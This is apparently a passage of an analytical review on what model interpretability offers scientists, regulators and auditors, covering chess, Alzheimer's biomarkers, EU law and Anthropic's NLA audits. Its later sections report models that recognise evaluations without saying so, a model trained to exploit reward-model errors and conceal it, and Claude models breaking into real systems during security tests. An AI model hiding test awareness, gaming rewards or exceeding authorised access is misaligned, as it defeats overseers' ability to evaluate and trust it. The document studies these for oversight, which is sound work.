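All four players improved, and they had no help from AlphaZero in the third phase, as a test of learning requires. But each player had few puzzles, and a single lucky guess would account for the fourth player's gain.

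The gain is also less certain than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report that players solved an average of 0.85 more puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If each change is a whole number of puzzles, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least about 0.32 for that average and those counts. At 0.32, the gain is still statistically significant, but it would be borderline if the changes were more uneven.

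A bigger problem is the lack of a control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in positions unrelated to the concepts. Without one, the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the third phase or a general sense of how AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the second phase may have primed players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, though they think top players are less affected because such players look for those moves anyway.

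The researchers did include this control when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero. Training on examples of a concept helped it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples were useful. But the examples also helped it more when it was tested on random positions, so they must have taught it something general about good play as well. The grandmasters could have learned the same thing.

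The grandmasters couldn't have just copied moves, because the puzzles in the third phase were new, but they could have learned to imitate AlphaZero's style. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened the position around Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen successfully a few moves later, a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost the game.

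A player who understood this idea would use it only when the weakness matters. A player who had only learned that AlphaZero often plays surprising moves would use it too often. The third phase couldn't distinguish these two players, because every puzzle was an example of a concept the player had studied. A better test would add similar-looking positions where the natural move is best, and ask players to explain their plan as well as choose a move.

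The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the plans. One explained how a quiet queen move prepared a later pawn advance, and called that advance "not natural". But even the researchers found it hard to say exactly what the examples of a concept had in common. A chess player can use a concept without being able to state it, but a doctor who learned a new sign of disease this way would have trouble explaining a diagnosis to a patient or colleague.

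The researchers used the model's internals to select the puzzles, but the grandmasters never saw a vector, a feature or a graph. They learned from moves, as they would from an ordinary chess program. To find out whether the internals helped, the researchers would need to compare these puzzles with ones chosen without using the internals, such as positions where a strong program disagrees with most grandmasters.

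### Testing a hypothesis from a biological model

A scientist can check an idea from a model's internals against nature, so it is less important whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes such a case. Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with Prima Mente, which built the model Pleiades.

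Pleiades is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DNA sequences and their methylation, the chemical marks on DNA. Prima Mente used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. The data came from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and calculated which features the diagnosis depended on most. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, not fragment length. Researchers already used fragment length to look for cancer but had not systematically tried it for Alzheimer's.

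The hypothesis was that fragment length alone can help detect the disease. To test it, the researchers built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate variables.
2. They resampled the training data 100 times and kept the 11 variables that proved useful in at least 90 of the samples.
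3. They fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum that produces a probability, to those 11 variables.
4. They tested it on 25 people from a different study.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78 in the new group, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A classifier built the same way from methylation reached only 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79). One that combined fragment length, methylation and the cell types the DNA came from reached 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97). It did no better than chance on data from people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that it doesn't detect brain disease in general.

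With only 25 people, the intervals are wide and overlap, so it is too early to say that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that the signal could also come from how a laboratory stores and processes blood, which can affect fragment length, rather than from the disease. Testing people from a second study makes an artefact specific to the first less likely, but ruling one out would require a larger group and laboratory experiments. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades is now in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. That study may show whether the full model is useful, but not whether Goodfire found the right reason for its predictions.

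Despite these limits, this is a clearer example of learning from a model's internals than the chess study, because the features led to a specific claim that anyone with the data can test without understanding SAEs or trusting the feature labels. If fragment length keeps predicting Alzheimer's in larger groups, it will be useful even if Pleiades turns out to work differently than the features suggest. A doctor who uses a feature to judge one patient's diagnosis has no similar way to check it independently.

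The biologists' knowledge was also important. For example, they knew that 167 DNA letters is roughly the length that wraps around one of the proteins that package DNA, plus a short linker. Pleiades represented fragments near this length distinctively, which helped the researchers choose which lengths to measure.

Features from biological models are sometimes less reliable guides. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of their features matched entries in databases of known biology. But a feature can group genes because they are active together, even if none of them controls the others.

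To test whether the features reflect which genes control others, the study used experiments in which scientists had turned down individual genes. It covered 48 transcription factors, which are proteins that switch other genes on or off. The features responded specifically to the genes a factor controls for only three of the 48, or five when data from more tissues were added. A biologist would therefore have little basis for citing such a feature as evidence that one gene controls another, even if the feature's label matched a database.

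A feature may also work for some organisms and not for others. Evo 2, a model of DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on many genomes. In some it was active at the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active elsewhere. The feature scored 0.636 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's representations scored 0.680. The feature did respectably given that nobody trained it to find prophages, but a biologist looking for them would do better with the classifier.

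Experts also still have to work out what many features mean. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* applied an SAE to a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies, small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some features picked out parts of the protein that scientists already knew stabilise it, and others picked out parts that nobody had studied for this purpose. The researchers interpreted the features by hand, using their knowledge of proteins. Protein engineers could test the unstudied parts by replacing their amino acids one at a time and measuring whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

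## What interpretability offers overseers who are not specialists

Protein engineers can test an idea from a model's internals in a laboratory. A hospital manager deciding whether to keep the triage model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, has to judge the model itself and usually can't test its internals. Interpretability could still help them through direct or delegated oversight. In direct oversight, the person who uses, regulates or is affected by a model reads the explanation. In delegated oversight, specialists or AI agents examine the internals and report what they found, and the overseer must decide whether to believe them.

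### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include emergency patient triage, credit scoring and many medical devices. Three of its articles concern explanation and oversight:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret the output and use it properly. Most of what they must supply is ordinary documentation, such as the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any technical features that help to explain an output.
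- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay alert to overreliance, interpret the output, and override or stop the system.
- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, but not to a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

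The Act originally set Articles 13 and 14 to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a hospital has to check the current text to know when its suppliers must comply.

None of the three articles requires an account of a model's internals. A graph of the model would do little to satisfy Article 13 unless hospital staff could read it, and they would still need the accuracy figures. Article 14 is harder to satisfy because the overseer has to notice malfunctions, and the explanations that researchers have tested with clinicians have rarely helped with that. Article 86 is mainly about how an organisation reached its decision, so if a doctor overruled the triage model, even a perfect graph of the model would explain very little.

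In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on how automated decisions must be explained. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but telling people how far different data would have changed the result may be.

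The ruling therefore requires an explanation that is readable and faithful. A raw feature list or an unpruned graph would not meet this standard because the customer couldn't understand it, and neither would a fluent narration of a procedure the model hadn't used. A company could often meet the standard without interpretability by rerunning the model with a higher income for the customer and reporting the new score. The ruling covers only automated decisions, so it may not help a patient whose doctor makes the final decision, unless the doctor relies heavily on the model's output.

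The customer can't check whether an explanation describes what the model "actually applied". If a company withholds information as a trade secret, the Court requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. So even a personal right to an explanation can depend on oversight by someone else.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends telling users what a device does, what data the developer used, how well it performs for different groups, and what its limits are. This is close to what clinicians told Mingels and colleagues they wanted, and it doesn't require an explanation of the model's internals either.

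A separate US rule gives developers more reason to explain individual outputs. Some software that advises clinicians isn't regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. A pharmacist could review the basis for the warfarin message in seconds if it cited the entry for the two drugs in an interaction database. A graph with a "bleeding risk" feature would show how the model produced the message, but the pharmacist would still need the database to know whether the advice was right.

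### Showing internal readings to ordinary users

Very few experiments have given untrained people readings of a model's internals. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 online participants to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. About half of them then saw a chart of the personality predicted from the model's activations. The participants were ordinary users rather than domain experts, so the study tests direct oversight by the public.

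The researchers calculated the predictions for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, as follows:

1. For each trait, such as empathy, another AI model wrote five pairs of opposing instructions. One instruction asked for compassion, for example, and its opposite for detachment.
2. Llama answered 40 questions under each instruction, and the researchers averaged its activations over the answers that showed the trait and over those that showed its opposite.
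3. The difference between the two averages is the trait's direction, $\mathbf{b}$.
4. A user's instructions produce an activation $\mathbf{a}$ at their last token, and the score measures how far it points in that direction:

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

If $\mathbf{a}$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\mathbf{b}$ is $(0, 2)$, the score is $8 / 2 = 4$. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

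Before seeing any chart, participants predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each trait. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse. They expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and factual, and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter), than the scores indicated.

Karny and colleagues conclude that users can't reliably anticipate a chatbot's behaviour. But they compared the predictions with the internal scores, not with how the chatbots behaved in conversation, and some of the scores were poor measures of their traits. When the researchers generated instructions that asked for a trait at five levels, the level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in the score for five of the eight pairs of opposing traits. For hallucination it accounted for only 34%, so the participants who expected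 a factual chatbot may have been right.

The rescaling could also have made people look too optimistic. The researchers set the top of each scale using instructions that demanded as much of the trait as possible. Some of these were a single sentence long, and the researchers had noticed that short instructions produce larger scores. Ordinary instructions could therefore get a modest score even if the chatbot was as warm as its designer expected. Participants' predictions did correlate with the scores for all 15 traits, so they had some sense of how the chatbots differed.

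After chatting for up to ten minutes, people who had seen the chart trusted their chatbot more, averaging 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13 for the others ($p = 0.042$). The chart may not have caused all of this difference, because the same group had reported slightly higher trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach significance.

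The chart had no detectable effect on what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 versions of their instructions, compared with 1.58 for the others, and their chatbots had similar scores. They were no more confident than the others that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet they rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again.

One participant's comment shows how the chart could have helped. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the model gave them little weight, and then received false information from the chatbot. In this case, a layperson understood a correct warning drawn from a model's internals. Most participants may have had no such reason to revise their chatbots, since both groups were very satisfied with their designs. A fairer test would give people instructions with hidden faults and count how many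 faults they fixed with and without the chart.

### How specialists used NLAs to audit Claude

The evidence for delegated oversight is stronger. Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

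Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each involving a different language. The model seemed to treat the user as "really" a speaker of that language. They suspected that the training data contained messages translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found examples that fit.

This finding is persuasive because the evidence doesn't depend on the NLA being right. Anyone who reads both languages can see that an English question has a Russian answer. A manager could understand the diagnosis and its evidence without knowing what an activation is. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the problem.

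Other findings from such audits are harder for an outsider to check. Developers stage situations to test whether a model behaves dangerously, and the results mean less if the model recognises the test. According to Anthropic, NLA descriptions contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of trials that gave it a chance to do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files. In those trials, the model never said it suspected a test. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of conversations with real users.

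Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered them the other way. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

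The checks support comparing tests with ordinary use, but 26% is not the share of problems on which the model believed it was in a test. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the whole response if any one of them mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false mention, the share of responses counted by mistake would be $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22%, compared with about 5% if they had read only ten points. The low figure for real users suggests that false mentions are much rarer than that in ordinary conversations. Even so, the percentage depends on how many points the researchers read, and they advise using it only for comparisons.

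### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can measure how often NLAs lead an auditor to the correct conclusion only if they already know what is wrong with the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. This version had learned about the errors from invented documents describing a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 of them, including scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor.

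The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It questioned the model, used the tools the researchers had given it, and wrote a report. It succeeded if the report established that the model knew about the reward model's errors. This knowledge was the common cause of the model's odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them.

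Sparse autoencoders didn't help because they had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected those habits. NLA descriptions of the same behaviour sometimes referred to "known reward model biases". Free text has an advantage here over a fixed dictionary of features, at least when the dictionary comes from general data that doesn't contain the idea.

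The advantage depended on conditions that a real auditor might not have. The researchers trained the NLA at the layer where earlier research had shown that the model represented the reward model's errors. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned particular habits but not their common cause. Agents that could search the documents from the model's initial training did well without NLAs, and adding NLAs did not improve their results. NLAs helped when the agents also had the data from later training, because the agents tended to search that data and overlook the invented documents.

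All these auditors were interpretability specialists or AI agents. A physician would see the danger in a model that avoids telling people to see a doctor, and could judge which of its answers were harmful. But the physician would probably not connect this habit with the model putting chocolate in an omelette. NLAs helped the agents make that connection, but did not help them find significantly more of the habits.

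### What an outside reader could conclude

A hospital or government that relies on such audits mostly learns about them from the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

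METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

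The reviewers' reason matters more to a non-specialist than their agreement. People can measure a model's abilities by giving it tasks, without examining its internals. The reassurance from such tests weakens as models improve, and the argument then has to rely more on evidence about a model's aims. Interpretability is supposed to help provide that evidence, but this review gives an outsider little reason to think current methods are good enough.

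The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged Anthropic's account of its tests without repeating them. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of only the public version would have been too optimistic.

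### What makes a delegated finding trustworthy

Patients rely on radiologists' reports without being able to read scans. Their reliance is partly justified, because studies have measured how often radiologists are wrong and a second radiologist can read the same scan. Measured error rates and independent second readings are less available for audits of AI models.

Error rates matter most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor finds such motives 15% of the time and never accuses a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is still

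$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 8.6\%$$

A report that finds no fault should hardly change a regulator's view of the model. Repeating the audit would help only if the auditor missed different things each time, and an NLA trained at the wrong layer might miss the same thing every time. The 15% rate comes from one artificial model, so the rate for a real fault could be very different. The benchmark's only target was a faulty model, so it can't show how often an auditor with NLAs would report a fault in a sound one.

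Developers could measure both rates by giving auditors a mixture of faulty and sound models without revealing which is which. This works for faults that researchers know how to plant. On the larger question of whether a model might try to escape human control, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure the risk. Developers publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that plans for outside groups to "verify" safety claims are premature because companies don't yet make claims precise enough to verify.

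Outside researchers can replicate the NLA method more easily than the findings. Anthropic has released the code and trained NLAs for several open models, and another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a very similar method. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on an open model and found weaknesses, though their work isn't fully independent because Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. An outside team can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6 without its activations and training data. Until one can, the best substitute is agreement between different methods applied by the same company. Anthropic says it tries to corroborate NLA findings this way before fully trusting them, because the descriptions can contain invented details.

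Access to a company's data lets outsiders look for what the company missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while collecting material METR had requested, before METR had read anything. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as serious.

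Giving evaluators more access doesn't always give the public more evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its conclusions depended on them, so readers can tell how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the reasoning.

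They also have to trust the evaluator. Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside an AI company to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses these ties and the fact that it shares a building with some AI company staff. Despite the ties, it has criticised Anthropic publicly in its reviews. But Gyges is right that METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors when it dislikes their findings.
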